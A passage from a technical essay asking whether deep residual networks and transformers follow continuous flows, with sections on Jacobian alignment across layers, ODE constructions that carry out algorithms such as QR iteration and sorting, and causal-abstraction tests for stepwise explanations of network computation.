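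For 64,000 individual hidden states, the same method gave a median of 17%, with a range from 2% to 25% across layers. Averaging over contexts removes much of a block's response to a particular context. The evidence for nonlinear motion therefore comes mainly from the individual states, and a nearly affine law for averages doesn't imply one for single prompts.

The rest of the unexplained variance need not be random, because the equation leaves out the streams at other positions. Even if a model's streams jointly followed an ODE exactly, each stream would look noisy when analyzed on its own.

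#### Rotation and density

Some descriptions of transformers treat each layer as moving the state downhill on a landscape. Such motion has no rotational part, because a state cannot return to its starting point by only going downhill. Quemy found that the best-fitting landscape, in 16 coordinates, left between 4% and 45% of the explainable step as rotation. The exact share is uncertain, because a stronger penalty on complicated landscapes raised the 4% at the last layer to 19%, and reducing the number of coordinates can by itself create a rotational share of up to 23%.

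The tokens also showed no tendency to drift towards regions dense with other tokens. For 48% of tokens, the step pointed partly towards higher density, compared with 49% when Quemy paired each step with another token's density gradient. These results are evidence against particular landscapes but not against a flow, because an ODE can rotate states as well as move them downhill.

#### Running the equation on its own

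Generating a whole path is harder than predicting one step from a real state, because each step after the first starts from the equation's own output. Quemy started held-out tokens at their real initial states and applied the fitted law twelve times, with new noise at each step. The simulated tokens ended up too close together. Their spread was 53% of the real tokens' spread halfway through the network and about a quarter of it after the last layer.

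The likely cause is that the noise term contains lasting differences between tokens. If the equation underestimates a token's movement in some direction at one layer, it tends to do so again at later layers, so the errors add up, whereas independent noise would partly cancel. When Quemy gave each simulated token the full sequence of errors from one real token, the spread stayed between 93% and 119% of the real spread until the final layer, where it still fell to 47%.

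This is evidence against an SDE in which each token's next state depends only on its current state and fresh noise at every layer. An ODE for the whole prompt is still possible, because the context that the single-token equation omits persists from layer to layer and could cause the lasting errors.

### A new map at every layer

Neither equation tests whether the rule varies smoothly with depth, because Quemy fits a separate aₗ to each layer, and Sarfati and colleagues compute a separate rotation and stretch for each. Twelve unrelated affine maps could predict held-out steps as well as twelve samples from one smooth F. In Quemy's comparisons, the only rule shared by all layers is a control that gives every token the same distribution of steps, whatever its state. It predicts much worse than a separate distribution for each layer, so the steps change with depth, but they could change gradually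 or abruptly.

One could answer the question with the same data by fitting maps at every second layer, interpolating the maps for the layers in between, and using the interpolated maps to predict the steps of held-out tokens. If they predicted nearly as well as maps fitted to those layers directly, the layers would behave like samples of a smoothly changing rule. If not, the sequence of maps would only be a compressed description of separate layers.

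### Do layers respond to the same directions?

Jacobians offer a more direct way to compare the rules of different layers. A layer's Jacobian is the matrix that gives the change in its update when the hidden state changes slightly. If F varies smoothly with both h and s, neighbouring layers should have nearly equal Jacobians. The singular value decomposition of a Jacobian pairs input directions with the output directions in which the update responds, and each singular value gives the strength of that response.

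#### Alignment in ResNets

Li and Papyan (2024), in *Residual Alignment*, compared the Jacobians of residual blocks in ResNets trained on five image datasets. Most of the networks had 16 blocks, either fully connected or convolutional. After training, the top singular vectors of one block's Jacobian were close to those of most other blocks. The number of shared directions grew with the number of classes. The blocks were not aligned at initialization, and an eight-block network without skip connections did not develop alignment.

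In a fully connected network trained on CIFAR-10, the largest singular value at block i was close to 1/i from about the fifth block onwards. Here i is the block's position within one network, so 1/i is different from the factor 1/L in earlier sections. A block that responds with strength 1/i in its input direction multiplies that component of the state by 1 + 1/i. A component that starts at 1 becomes 2, 3 and then 4, so the states are equally spaced on a line. Li and Papyan observed such lines in the trained networks.

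Along a shared direction, each of these blocks is an exact Euler step for

dh/ds = h/s,

since (1/L)·h/(i/L) = h/i. Li and Papyan accordingly conclude that "simple ODEs emerge" in the directions that the blocks share. For a single network this is a fair description of those directions. However, a deeper network that kept the 1/i rule would extend the line at the same spacing instead of dividing it into smaller steps, so the pattern does not by itself imply an ODE limit.

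Strong weight decay probably contributed to the alignment. Li and Papyan chose a large value because it strengthens the effect, which their theory explains using a simplified problem. In this problem, training can set the Jacobians freely, subject to a penalty on their squared size. Each layer multiplies a direction by 1 plus its strength, so two layers can multiply it by 4 with strengths 1 and 1, for a penalty of 1² + 1² = 2, or with strengths 3 and 0, for a penalty of 9. The penalty is smaller when the layers use the same direction and share the multiplication equally, and Li and Papyan prove that one of the best solutions has this form. Their networks were also far from the best image classifiers, with CIFAR-10 test accuracies of 58% for the fully connected networks and 87% to 89% for the convolutional ones.

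#### Alignment in language models

Aubry, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Block Coupling and its Correlation with Generalization in LLMs*, found a related pattern in more than 30 pretrained language models, most with over a billion weights. They computed how each block's update at a token position responds to the stream at that position. In trained models, the top singular vectors of one block's response also fitted other blocks, but in untrained models they did not. In Pythia-6.9B and Pythia-12B, this agreement grew during training and became strongest between neighbouring layers. A gradually changing rule would produce this locality, so the result is the best evidence here that part of the rule persists from one layer to the next.

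The coupling score needs careful reading. To compare two layers, Aubry and colleagues write the first layer's Jacobian in terms of the second layer's top K singular vectors, which gives a matrix A. If the directions match, A is a diagonal matrix containing the first layer's singular values, S. The score is

c = 1 − |A − S| / (sum of the top K singular values),

where |A − S| is the square root of the sum of squared entries. A second layer with the same directions but five times the strength would still score 1. Conversely, layers with no directions in common do not score 0. With ten equal singular values and A = 0, the score is 1 − 1/√10, or 0.68. The contrast with untrained models is therefore more informative than the score itself. Across models, average coupling was correlated with benchmark results (R² = 0.8), but this does not show that better models are closer to a flow.

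Aubry and colleagues also measured how straight the paths are. They rescaled every update to length 1, added the updates up, and divided the number of layers, L, by the length of the sum. A straight path gives 1, and mutually perpendicular updates give √L. The average was 4.25 in trained models and 6.54 in untrained ones. For a model with 32 layers, perpendicular updates would give 5.66, and a score of 4.25 would correspond to an average cosine of only 0.025 between pairs of updates. Training makes the paths straighter, but they remain far from straight lines. A mean ODE would still allow such paths.

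Layers can have aligned Jacobians but nearly unrelated updates because a Jacobian describes only how the update changes with the state. For example, two layers could compute the updates Jh + b and Jh − b, with the same matrix J and opposite shifts. Their Jacobians would be identical, but for small h they would push the state in opposite directions. The shift, which the Jacobian omits, may be large. In Quemy's averaged trajectories, a shift common to all tokens made up a median of 76% of the squared length of the steps. Experiments that delete or swap whole layers are a useful complement to Jacobian comparisons because they affect both the shift and the response to the state.

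## Can a smooth flow carry out an algorithm step by step?

Even if a trained network followed an ODE closely, its computation could consist of steps. Mathematicians have constructed ODEs whose solutions pass through the successive states of a counter, of a standard eigenvalue algorithm, and of a Turing machine, the idealized computer used to define what programs can compute. The main difficulty is making decisions. If an algorithm treats two nearby states differently, the flow has to pull them apart, which requires a large Lipschitz constant.

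### A rotating counter

A counter modulo 4 goes through the values 0, 1, 2 and 3 and then returns to 0. To build one from a flow, place the four values at the points (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), and let the plane turn by 90° per unit of time:

dx/dt = −(π/2)·y, dy/dt = (π/2)·x.

Here t counts the steps of the algorithm. Fitting k steps into a depth-time of 1 means running the flow k times as fast.

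The state reaches the next of the four points at each whole-number time. At t = 2.5 it is at (−0.71, −0.71), which represents no counter value. The motion is smooth, but the count is still exact because the reading rule uses only whole-number times.

Branicky's *Universal Computation and Other Capabilities of Hybrid and Continuous Dynamical Systems* (1993) gives a general definition of simulation that fits this case. It requires a fixed time interval and a continuous readout that applies to some of the states. The flow simulates a discrete rule if running it for k intervals and then reading the state gives the same result as reading the state first and then applying the rule k times. Branicky calls the states with a readout "valid" and the others "don't care" states, like the voltages in a digital circuit that count as neither 0 nor 1. The interval has to be fixed because an oscillator read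 at freely chosen times could match any sequence of numbers between −1 and 1, so a match alone does not mean that the flow follows the rule step by step.

Two steps of the counter rotate the plane by 180 degrees, which sends x to −x. No flow on a line can produce this map.

### Suspending a map in a flow

Suspension turns any reversible rule g into a flow, as long as g and its inverse are continuous. Each state x has a segment of length 1, and u is the position along it. The flow moves along the segment at speed 1 without changing x. The end of the segment for x is the same point as the start of the segment for g(x), so a flow that starts at u = 0 on the segment for x reaches the start of the segment for g(x) after one unit of time.

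For the counter, the four segments join into a circle, and the flow goes around it once every four units of time, like the rotating counter. For the rule x → −x on the interval from −1 to 1, the segments form a Möbius strip, which is a strip whose ends are joined with a half twist.

The new space has one more dimension than the old one, but it may need additional coordinates to fit into ordinary space. A Möbius strip, for example, is two-dimensional but needs at least three coordinates. Branicky cites a theorem by Zhidkov that 2n + 1 coordinates are enough for a reversible rule on a closed and bounded set in n dimensions. For the interval, n is 1, so the theorem also gives three coordinates.

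Suspension shows that a flow can reproduce the steps of g, but not how to compute g(x), because the rule for joining the segments already contains g. A more informative example would be a flow whose equation can be written down without already knowing the algorithm's results.

### The QR algorithm as a flow

The QR algorithm computes the eigenvalues of a matrix, the factors by which it stretches certain directions. For a symmetric matrix A, it repeats two operations:

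1. Factor the matrix as QR, where Q is orthogonal (it preserves all lengths and angles) and R has only zeros below its diagonal.
2. Multiply the factors in the opposite order to get the next matrix, RQ.

Since R = QᵀA, the next matrix is QᵀAQ. This is the same transformation in different coordinates, so it has the same eigenvalues as A. As the algorithm repeats, the off-diagonal entries shrink towards zero and the diagonal entries approach the eigenvalues.

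To turn the algorithm into a flow, suppose that all eigenvalues of A are positive. The power A^t then exists for every real number t. Factor it as

A^t = Q(t)R(t),

with positive numbers on the diagonal of R(t), and define A(t) = Q(t)ᵀAQ(t). At t = 1, this is one step of the QR algorithm. For t = 2, let A = Q₁R₁, and let the first iterate be A₁ = Q₁ᵀAQ₁ = Q₂R₂. Then

A² = AQ₁R₁ = Q₁A₁R₁ = (Q₁Q₂)(R₂R₁).

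The first bracket is orthogonal and the second has zeros below its diagonal, so Q(2) = Q₁Q₂, and A(2) is the second iterate. The same argument works for every whole number.

For example, the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) has eigenvalues 3 and 1. At time t, its off-diagonal entry is 2·3^t/(9^t + 1), which gives the following values.

| t | Upper left entry | Off-diagonal entry | Lower right entry |
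|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.8660 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 2.8 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| 1.5 | 2.929 | 0.3712 | 1.071 |
| 2 | 2.976 | 0.2195 | 1.024 |
| 3 | 2.997 | 0.0740 | 1.003 |

The rows for whole values of t are the QR iterates. The matrix at t = 0.5 also makes sense as a stage of the computation, unlike the counter's state at t = 2.5. Its eigenvalues are still 3 and 1, and it is closer to diagonal than the matrix at t = 0. It comes from factoring the square root of A instead of A itself, and a second half step of the same kind gives exactly the first QR iterate. Steps of one tenth would follow the same course. Whole steps have no special role in the flow, but they are convenient because they require no roots of A.

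#### Sampling and approximating

*Linear Algebra Algorithms as Dynamical Systems* (Chu, 2008) credits Symes with discovering the connection between smooth flows and the QR algorithm while studying the Toda lattice, a chain of particles in which neighbours interact through exponential forces. If a matrix X(t) follows the Toda equation, the exponentials of X(0), X(1), X(2) and so on are successive QR iterates. Deift, Nanda and Tomei built on this work in *Ordinary differential equations and the symmetric eigenvalue problem* (1983). *Fifty Years of KdV* (2019) credits them with the "Stroboscope Theorem", which gives a flow that passes through the QR iterates themselves at integer times. They obtained this flow by replacing the matrix with its logarithm in one part of the Toda equation, according to *The Toda lattice, old and new* (2015).

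Chu distinguishes between an algorithm that approximates a flow, as Euler's method does, and one that samples it at whole times. The QR algorithm samples its flow. The equation is

dA/dt = AS − SA,

where S is the part of log A below the diagonal minus the transpose of that part. In the example, an Euler step of size 1 gives the matrix with rows (3.099, 1) and (1, 0.901). Its eigenvalues are 3.49 and 0.51, so a single step has already spoiled the answer. The QR step gives the exact solution at t = 1, with eigenvalues 3 and 1. The states of an algorithm can therefore lie on a smooth path even if its steps are nothing like Euler steps for the equation of that path, as with the Euler-trained pendulum network.

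The match covers the basic algorithm, but practical versions also use shifts. At each step, they choose a new number μ to speed up convergence, subtract it from every diagonal entry before factoring, and add it back afterwards. *How long does it take to compute the eigenvalues* (2012) shows that each shifted step comes from a flow of the same type, built from the shifted matrix. But the flow changes whenever μ does, and in 2008 Chu considered it an open question how to model the practical rules for choosing μ as a dynamical system.

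### Flows that sort

Sorting looks like a task made up of comparisons and swaps, but a flow can do it without either. Brockett (1988), in *Dynamical Systems That Sort Lists, Diagonalize Matrices and Solve Linear Programming Problems*, studied the equation

dH/dt = [H, [H, N]],

where H and N are symmetric matrices and [A, B] means AB − BA. Like the QR flow, it preserves the eigenvalues of H. To sort a list in decreasing order, put its numbers on the diagonal of H and let N be a diagonal matrix whose entries decrease.

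With two numbers, let H have rows (a, b) and (b, c), and let N have 1 and 0 on its diagonal. The equation becomes

da/dt = 2b², dc/dt = −2b², db/dt = −b(a − c).

The entry a can only grow and c can only shrink, so the larger number ends up first. If b is zero, nothing moves, even when the list is out of order, so a small value of b is needed to start the motion. For the list (1, 3) with b = 0.01, b grows to 1 at about t = 2.65. By t = 5.3 it is back at 0.01, and the diagonal is very nearly (3, 1).

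Halfway through, the diagonal is (2, 2), which is neither the original list nor the sorted one. The matrix at that moment is the starting matrix of the QR example, and from there on it passes through the same matrices at a different speed. (Sorting is common among such flows. Kodama and McLaughlin (1995), in *Explicit Integration of the Full Symmetric Toda Hierarchy and the Sorting Property*, prove that the Toda flow sorts too, for typical symmetric matrices.)

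Brockett shows that his equation is equivalent to a gradient flow, which here increases the sum of the products of corresponding diagonal entries of H and N. That sum is largest when both diagonals are in the same order. The same equation can solve linear programming problems, which involve maximizing a linear function under linear constraints. Helmke (1993), in *Isospectral Flows and Linear Programming*, proves that the flow approaches the solution exponentially fast.

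The sorting flow gives the same output as bubble sort, which repeatedly swaps neighbours that are in the wrong order. But no moment of the flow corresponds to a comparison or a finished swap. So the fact that a flow sorts doesn't show that it carries out a particular sorting algorithm.

### A Turing machine in three dimensions

Branicky proves that flows can do much more than these special cases. A Turing machine has a finite set of internal states and an unlimited tape of cells, and at each step it reads and writes one cell and moves to a neighbouring one. Branicky encodes the tape to the left of the machine as the digits of one whole number, and the tape to the right, together with the internal state, as the digits of another. He can then combine the two numbers, a and b, into one, such as 2^a·3^b. One step of the machine becomes a function G from whole numbers to whole numbers, and to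 run the machine, the flow has to apply G repeatedly.

#### How the clock works

Letting a single variable move towards its next value does not work in general. When a counter modulo 4 goes from 3 back to 0, it passes 2 on the way. If its target depended on its current position, the target would then change to 3. Branicky therefore uses two variables, x and z, and a clock τ:

- dx/dt = −r·(x − G(round(z)))·S₁(τ)
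- dz/dt = −r·(z − round(x))·S₂(τ)
- dτ/dt = 1

The switches S₁ and S₂ are computed from the sine wave sin(πτ). S₁ is zero until the sine exceeds a small positive threshold, then rises continuously to 1 and returns to zero before the sine becomes negative. S₂ does the same for the negative half of the wave, so at most one switch is on at any time.

Suppose x and z are both 3. In the first half of the cycle, z stays at 3 while x moves towards G(3) = 0. x passes through 2 and 1 on the way, but this doesn't change its target, which depends only on z. In the second half, x stays still and z moves to 0. Each cycle computes the next value in x and then copies it to z.

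The rounding function is continuous, staying constant within 1/3 of each whole number and rising steeply in between. If z has drifted to 3.1, the target of x is still exactly 0, so the error does not carry over to the next step. Setting r = 24 satisfies Branicky's conditions for this counter. Each switch is then fully on for at least half a unit of time, during which the distance to the target shrinks by a factor of at least e¹², or about 160,000.

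#### Unlimited tapes and lost information

For machines with finitely many configurations, all the functions in this construction have finite Lipschitz constants. A Turing machine's tape has no fixed limit, so the numbers encoding it can be arbitrarily large, and x may have to cover any distance in half a cycle. A pull proportional to the distance takes longer to cover larger distances. Branicky instead uses a pull proportional to the cube of the distance, which brings x close to its target in half a unit of time from any starting point, but the cube has no finite Lipschitz constant over the whole line. With smooth functions for the switches and the rounding, the result is a smooth three-dimensional ODE that can simulate any Turing machine, including a universal one.

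The construction also handles irreversible rules. If G sends both 0 and 1 to 0, the two solutions come close enough together that the readout maps them to the same value. When the ODE has a finite Lipschitz constant, the solutions never merge, so the flow retains a tiny difference that the algorithm discards.

Branicky remarks that it is perhaps trivial that ODEs can compute anything, because one can write down the equations for the circuits of a personal computer. His theorem also shows that three coordinates are enough, even for an unlimited memory.

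### Measuring the work by the length of the path

Running time is a poor measure of how much a flow computes, because multiplying the right-hand side of an ODE by 1,000 makes the state follow the same path in a thousandth of the time. An extra coordinate can even make the system keep speeding up as it runs, but neither change shortens the path.

Bournez, Graça and Pouly (2016), in *Polynomial Time Corresponds to Solutions of Polynomial Ordinary Differential Equations*, study ODEs whose right-hand sides are polynomials and measure computation by the length of the path the solution traces. A Turing machine runs in polynomial time if its number of steps is at most a constant times a fixed power of the input's length. The problems it can solve in polynomial time are the ones that polynomial ODEs can solve along paths of polynomial length. In this setting, replacing discrete steps with continuous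 motion therefore saves or adds at most a polynomial factor.

In an earlier version of the paper, part of the construction runs in cycles of four time units and updates different variables in different parts of the cycle, much as Branicky's clock does. But if a coordinate of a solution to a polynomial ODE is constant over any interval, it is constant at all times. A variable that is updated later can therefore only stay approximately still while it is inactive, and the proof has to account for the resulting errors.

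The length of the path also depends on how the flow stores its data. If a tape of decimal digits is stored as one whole number, moving the machine by one cell shifts every digit, so with 20 digits the state may have to travel about 10²⁰ in a single step. Storing the digits after a decimal point keeps the distances short, but then two tapes that differ only in the twentieth digit are 10⁻²⁰ apart. Branicky uses whole numbers to guarantee a minimum distance between configurations. A hidden state with thousands of coordinates can avoid both problems by storing symbols in separate coordinates, but it can then hold only a limited number of symbols.

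### The price of a decision

Keeping different cases far apart matters because a flow needs time or speed to separate them. If F has Lipschitz constant K, the distance between two states grows by at most a factor of e^K in a depth-time of 1. Sending 0.49 to 0 and 0.51 to 1 increases their distance from 0.02 to 1, a factor of 50, so K must be at least ln 50, or about 3.9. This is also enough for these two inputs, because the ODE

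dx/ds = (ln 50)·(x − 0.5)

takes them exactly to 0 and 1. If the inputs are only a millionth apart, K must be at least 13.8.

Making such a decision gradually does not require a larger K. A single residual block that separates 0.49 and 0.51 in this way needs an update with a Lipschitz constant of at least 49. Two blocks that share the separation equally need updates with constants of 6.1 each, or 12.1 in total. For ten blocks the total is 4.8, and it approaches 3.9 as the number of blocks grows.

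#### Why exact branching is impossible

A flow with finite K can't send every number below 0.5 to 0 and every number above 0.5 to 1, because its output depends continuously on its input and can't jump from one value to the other. In the ODE above, an input of 0.5 stays at 0.5, and inputs near it end up between 0 and 1. Ordinary networks with finite weights and continuous activation functions have the same limitation, because they also compute continuous functions. Selecting the highest-scoring option can produce the jump, but that operation is not part of the flow.

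Branicky shows that the limitation remains even when either answer is acceptable in close cases. His example is an arbiter, a device that must decide within a fixed time which of two buttons someone pressed first, but may name either if the presses are nearly simultaneous. Branicky proves that no system of ODEs with a finite Lipschitz constant and a continuous readout can do this. The correct answer changes as the difference between the pressing times goes from clearly negative to clearly positive. Somewhere in between, two almost equal differences must lead to opposite answers, and the flow cannot separate them far enough in the time allowed.

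Adding discrete switches to the ODEs makes an arbiter possible, and so does dropping the fixed deadline. Branicky's theorem does not rule out a device whose decision time grows as ln(1/ρ), where ρ is the difference between the pressing times, and he refers to a design for one. A neural ODE that always stops at depth-time 1 can't run longer on hard cases. An adaptive solver's extra evaluations make the solution more accurate but don't extend it past that time.

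#### Leaving a gap between cases

A smooth flow can branch if the valid inputs leave a gap. If no input lies between 0.49 and 0.51, a flow can send those below the gap to a small region around 0 and those above it to a small region around 1, with a Lipschitz constant that depends on the gap. Branicky's simulation relies on such gaps at every step. Its rounding function is reliable within 1/3 of each whole number, and each cycle brings the state back well inside that range, so the cases are as far apart at later decisions as they were at the beginning.

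Decisions in separate coordinates can happen at the same time without increasing the Lipschitz constant K of F, but decisions that depend on each other must happen in sequence. If ten such decisions share a total depth-time of 1, at least one takes no more than a tenth of it. If each has to increase a distance by a factor of 50, K must be at least 10·ln 50, or about 39.

A residual network that discretizes such a flow needs many layers per decision to stay close to it. At the smallest rate that works, the ODE increases the distance by a factor of 50 per decision. Two Euler steps increase it by a factor of only 8.7, ten steps by 27, and a hundred by 46. Training could make the updates large enough that two layers would do, but the network would then no longer follow the ODE that its updates define, as with the Euler-trained pendulum network.

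## What makes a stepwise description true of a continuous process?

Flows can be constructed to carry out algorithms, so a smooth process can still compute in steps. Roughly speaking, a stepwise description of a flow that nobody designed this way, such as one produced by training, is true if it predicts how the flow continues, even after someone disturbs it. The difficulty is deciding how freely one may translate the flow's detailed states into states of the algorithm.

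### Smooth, therefore no algorithm?

The argument that a smooth limit excludes algorithms has two premises:

1. In the limit, no boundary between layers is special.
2. An algorithm needs special boundaries, where one step ends and the next begins.

The conclusion is that a network with a smooth limit does not carry out an algorithm.

Premise 1 is correct. If networks with 100 and 1,000 layers follow the same path, the shallower network's jump from layer 20 to layer 21 becomes ten small moves in the deeper one, and nothing sets its endpoints apart. (A particular depth-time can still be special, because F may change its character at, say, s = 0.5.)

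But the conclusion follows only if the boundaries in premise 2 have to lie between layers, and they don't. A step can also end when the state enters a new region. For example, take a flow that adds three numbers p, q and r. Its state also contains a running total m, a result y and a progress variable u, which all start at zero, and a speed v that depends on the input. The numbers p, q, r and v stay constant, and the rest follow

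- du/ds = v
- dm/ds = v·w(u)·(p + q)
- dy/ds = v·w(u − 1)·(m + r)

Here w(u) is 6u(1 − u) for u between 0 and 1 and zero elsewhere, so the area under its curve is 1. As u goes from 0 to 1, m rises from 0 to p + q and y stays at 0. Then, as u goes from 1 to 2, m stays constant and y rises to m + r. If p, q and r are 2, 3 and 4, m reaches 5 and then y reaches 9.

The rates vary continuously with the state, yet the flow performs two additions in a definite order. The first addition ends at depth-time 0.5 if v is 2 and at 0.25 if v is 4, which is near layer 50 and layer 25, respectively, in a 100-layer Euler version. The condition u = 1 therefore separates the additions for all inputs, while no single layer number does.

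### Layers, therefore an algorithm?

The reverse argument is that a network's computation is an algorithm because the network has a finite number of layers that run one after the other. In one sense this is trivially true, since "apply layer 1, then layer 2, and so on" is a procedure. But researchers who look for algorithms in a network want to know how it solves its task, and they can't learn that from the list of layers.

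A numerical solver, such as one that uses Euler's method, may predict a planet's orbit by advancing its position in one-hour steps. The planet itself moves continuously, so the steps are a feature of the approximation and not of the motion.

A network whose hidden states closely follow an ODE could be like this program, or like the Euler version of the adding flow, where many layers together make up one addition. Like both of these, a network that is far from any smooth path has discrete layers, and a single one of its layers could perform a complete operation.

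### Voltages and bits

Digital circuits are the strongest counterexample to the view that a continuous process cannot have a true discrete description. The voltages in a processor change continuously, and engineers model them with differential equations. Yet three features of the circuit make it literally true that the processor added two binary numbers.

**Separated ranges.** Suppose voltages below 0.3 volts count as 0 and those above 0.7 volts count as 1. Voltages in between have no digital meaning, and the circuit passes through them quickly.

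**Restoration.** Suppose also that every gate outputs less than 0.1 or more than 0.9 volts whenever its inputs are in the valid ranges. Noise of up to 0.2 volts between two gates then does no harm, because the next gate removes it, so a chain of a thousand gates is as reliable as a chain of two. Without restoration, a loss of 0.01 volts per stage would reduce a 0.9-volt signal to 0.7 volts after 20 stages.

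A clock can make a stepwise description true of a circuit whose voltages change continuously. When a four-bit counter goes from 0111 to 1000, all four voltages change, but not at exactly the same moment, so the circuit may briefly show a valid but wrong number, such as 0000 or 1111. The clock determines when other parts of the circuit read the result, and its period is long enough for the voltages to settle first.

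The clock's ticks differ from arbitrary sampling times because reading the voltages between ticks would give wrong answers. The time between ticks isn't fixed either, since an engineer can halve the clock's frequency and the processor will perform the same computation in twice the time. In the adding flow, u plays a similar role, and v sets the frequency.

The digital description can fail when an input changes just as the clock ticks, because a voltage may then stay in the middle range for too long. An arbiter that has to decide in a fixed time has the same problem. Designers make such failures very rare but can't eliminate them.

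A stepwise description doesn't always need all three features. The adding flow has no restoration, so an error of 0.1 in m becomes an error of 0.1 in y. This may be acceptable for a computation with few steps.

### A test for stepwise descriptions

The test starts from a coarse-graining τ, a map that assigns each valid detailed state to a state of the algorithm. Let Φ be the part of the flow between one reading and the next, and g one step of the algorithm. For every valid state x, the description must satisfy

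τ(Φ(x)) = g(τ(x)).

This is essentially Branicky's condition for a simulation, with τ as the readout, except that the readings need not be equally spaced in time. Mathematically, the coarse-graining commutes with the dynamics, so detailed states with the same translation must lead to states that also share a translation. Whatever τ leaves out therefore can't affect later translations.

In the adding flow, readings take place when u reaches 0, 1 and 2, and τ keeps p, q, r, m and y but drops v. τ can drop v because v affects when m reaches p + q but not the value m reaches.

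Coarse-graining blood cholesterol into a single total discards information needed to predict its effect on heart disease. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald et al., 2017) reports that some experiments found that higher total cholesterol increased heart disease, while others found that it reduced it. The total is the sum of two types, LDL and HDL, which have opposite effects. Two diets can raise the total equally, one through LDL and the other through HDL, and change the risk in opposite directions. As *Causality in cognitive neuroscience* (2020) points out, total cholesterol would be a legitimate variable if the disease depended only on the sum.

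#### Why the test needs interventions

Commuting on the states that normally occur is not enough. Suppose we replace the third equation of the adding flow with

dy/ds = v·w(u − 1)·(p + q + r).

During the second phase, m equals p + q, so this flow has the same hidden states as the original at every depth-time and for every input. No one could tell the two flows apart from recordings of undisturbed hidden states, however precise. But if we pause both flows at u = 1, change m from 5 to 10 and let them continue, the original ends with y = 14, as the two-step algorithm predicts. The new flow ends with y = 9 because it stores the right value in m during an undisturbed run but never uses it.

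Rubenstein and colleagues therefore require a second map, ω, which translates interventions on the detailed system into interventions on the simpler model. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, apply the same idea to algorithms. If L is the detailed system and H the algorithm, the condition is

τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

for every permitted intervention i. Lᵢ is the system after intervention i, and Run gives the resulting values of all its variables. For the adding flow, i sets m to 10 at u = 1, and ω(i) sets the algorithm's running total to 10. Rubenstein and colleagues state the condition for probability distributions, so it also covers noisy systems. They further require that every intervention in the simpler model corresponds to at least one in the detailed system.

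When the condition holds, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the system. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a small network for a task they call hierarchical equality. The network receives two pairs of values and determines whether both pairs match or both differ. The algorithm checks each pair and then compares the two results. In the first hidden layer, one unit holds the positive part of x₁ − x₂ and another the positive part of x₂ − x₁. These two units are equal only if the first pair matches, so together they correspond to the algorithm's variable for that pair. None of the units in the second hidden layer correspond to anything in the algorithm, so even in this small network, layers and steps do not match one to one.

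Trained networks rarely satisfy the condition exactly. Geiger and colleagues consider a network that follows an algorithm except on one pair of inputs, which it treats as equal although they differ. A more complicated algorithm that includes this exception would fit the network perfectly. The simpler one may still be the better explanation, because it lets us recognize the exception as a mistake and may help us predict more about new inputs.

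### With enough freedom, anything implements anything

Everything so far depends on the choice of τ. The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that, with a suitable choice, an ordinary rock implements every finite automaton, a machine with a fixed list of states and rules for moving between them. *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers, 1996) describes his construction for a rock from 12:00 to 12:07 and a machine that alternates between states A and B. The rock is never in the same total state twice, so one can define A as all the states it passes through in the first, third, fifth and seventh minutes, and B as all the others. The rock then goes through the sequence ABABABA, as the machine does. The same construction works for one pass through a seven-layer network, provided that no hidden state occurs twice.

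#### Chalmers's reply

Chalmers objects that Putnam's rock only reproduces one run. An implementation must make the right transition however it reached its current state, but the rock might have entered a different state if its surroundings had changed slightly. An implementation must also have the machine's other transitions, including those that did not occur in that run. The adding flow meets this requirement because it gives the right sum for any inputs and any value of m. In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) defends a weaker claim than Putnam's, that over a limited time every open system implements the trace of a single run. This is compatible with Chalmers's objection, but such a trace is not enough to predict what a network will do with a new prompt, because that depends on transitions that have not happened yet.

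Chalmers then shows that his own requirement is too weak. Suppose an object contains a clock, which reliably goes through a sequence of states, and a dial, which stays wherever someone sets it. The object can implement any automaton without inputs if each position of the dial is assigned a different starting state. An object can implement an automaton with inputs if it has the right outputs, a dial and a complete record of past inputs. A device that always prints zero and keeps such a record would implement a program that tests whether numbers are prime and then prints zero whatever the result.

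His remedy is to give the states internal structure. The algorithm's state becomes a list of components, each component must correspond to a separate physical part of the system, and the parts must be able to vary independently. Few objects have the right structure to implement a complicated algorithm.

#### The objection returns for neural networks

Chalmers's remedy is too strict for trained networks, which tend to spread each variable over many neurons. Geiger and colleagues describe a network that had learned hierarchical equality. No groups of its neurons matched the algorithm's variables, but some coordinates did after the space of hidden states was rotated. But if we allow rotations, it is hard to say why we shouldn't allow more complicated maps.

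In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that if any reversible map can be used at each layer to match a network's states to an algorithm's variables, then every network that solves a task implements every algorithm for that task. The theorem covers interventions that replace values with those from other inputs. It assumes that there are at most countably many possible inputs, no layer loses information about the input, every layer has states that lead to each possible output, and the network is large enough for the algorithm's variables to fit in the right order.

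If a flow starts different inputs at different states, its solutions never meet, so it satisfies the assumption that no information about the input is lost. A sufficiently complicated map can therefore recover any variable computed from the input, at any depth, whether or not the flow uses that variable.

Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps. Each test runs the network on two inputs and applies the map to both hidden states. It then replaces the coordinates assigned to a variable with those from the other input, applies the inverse map and runs the rest of the network. The score is the percentage of cases where the output matches the algorithm's prediction. They compared three kinds of map: selections of neuron groups, length-preserving linear maps, and reversible residual networks.

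On hierarchical equality, they used a three-layer network with 16 units per layer. With linear maps, the score for the two-comparison algorithm dropped sharply in the third layer, which suggests that the variables are no longer separate there. With nonlinear maps it was close to perfect in every layer. In networks with random weights, which had learned nothing, the best nonlinear map still scored over 80%. (For another algorithm, which copies the first input and then computes the answer in one step, all maps stayed near 50%. Further experiments suggested that the nonlinear map was too small for this case.)

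They also tested Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million weights on sentences like "Anna and Ben found a key, and Ben gave it to", which should continue with "Anna". The algorithm first determines the order of the names and then picks one. Nonlinear maps aligned this algorithm almost perfectly with randomly initialized models of every size. They also aligned it, though less accurately, with the fully trained 31- and 70-million-weight models, which cannot do the task.

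The theorem does not cover networks that fail the task, so these results go beyond it. They probably arise because the map does the computation instead of the network. After the swap, the inverse map can put the network into whatever state leads to the predicted output. A high score then shows that someone can steer the network, which may be possible even with a random network, but it does not show that the network computes the variable.

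### Restricting the map

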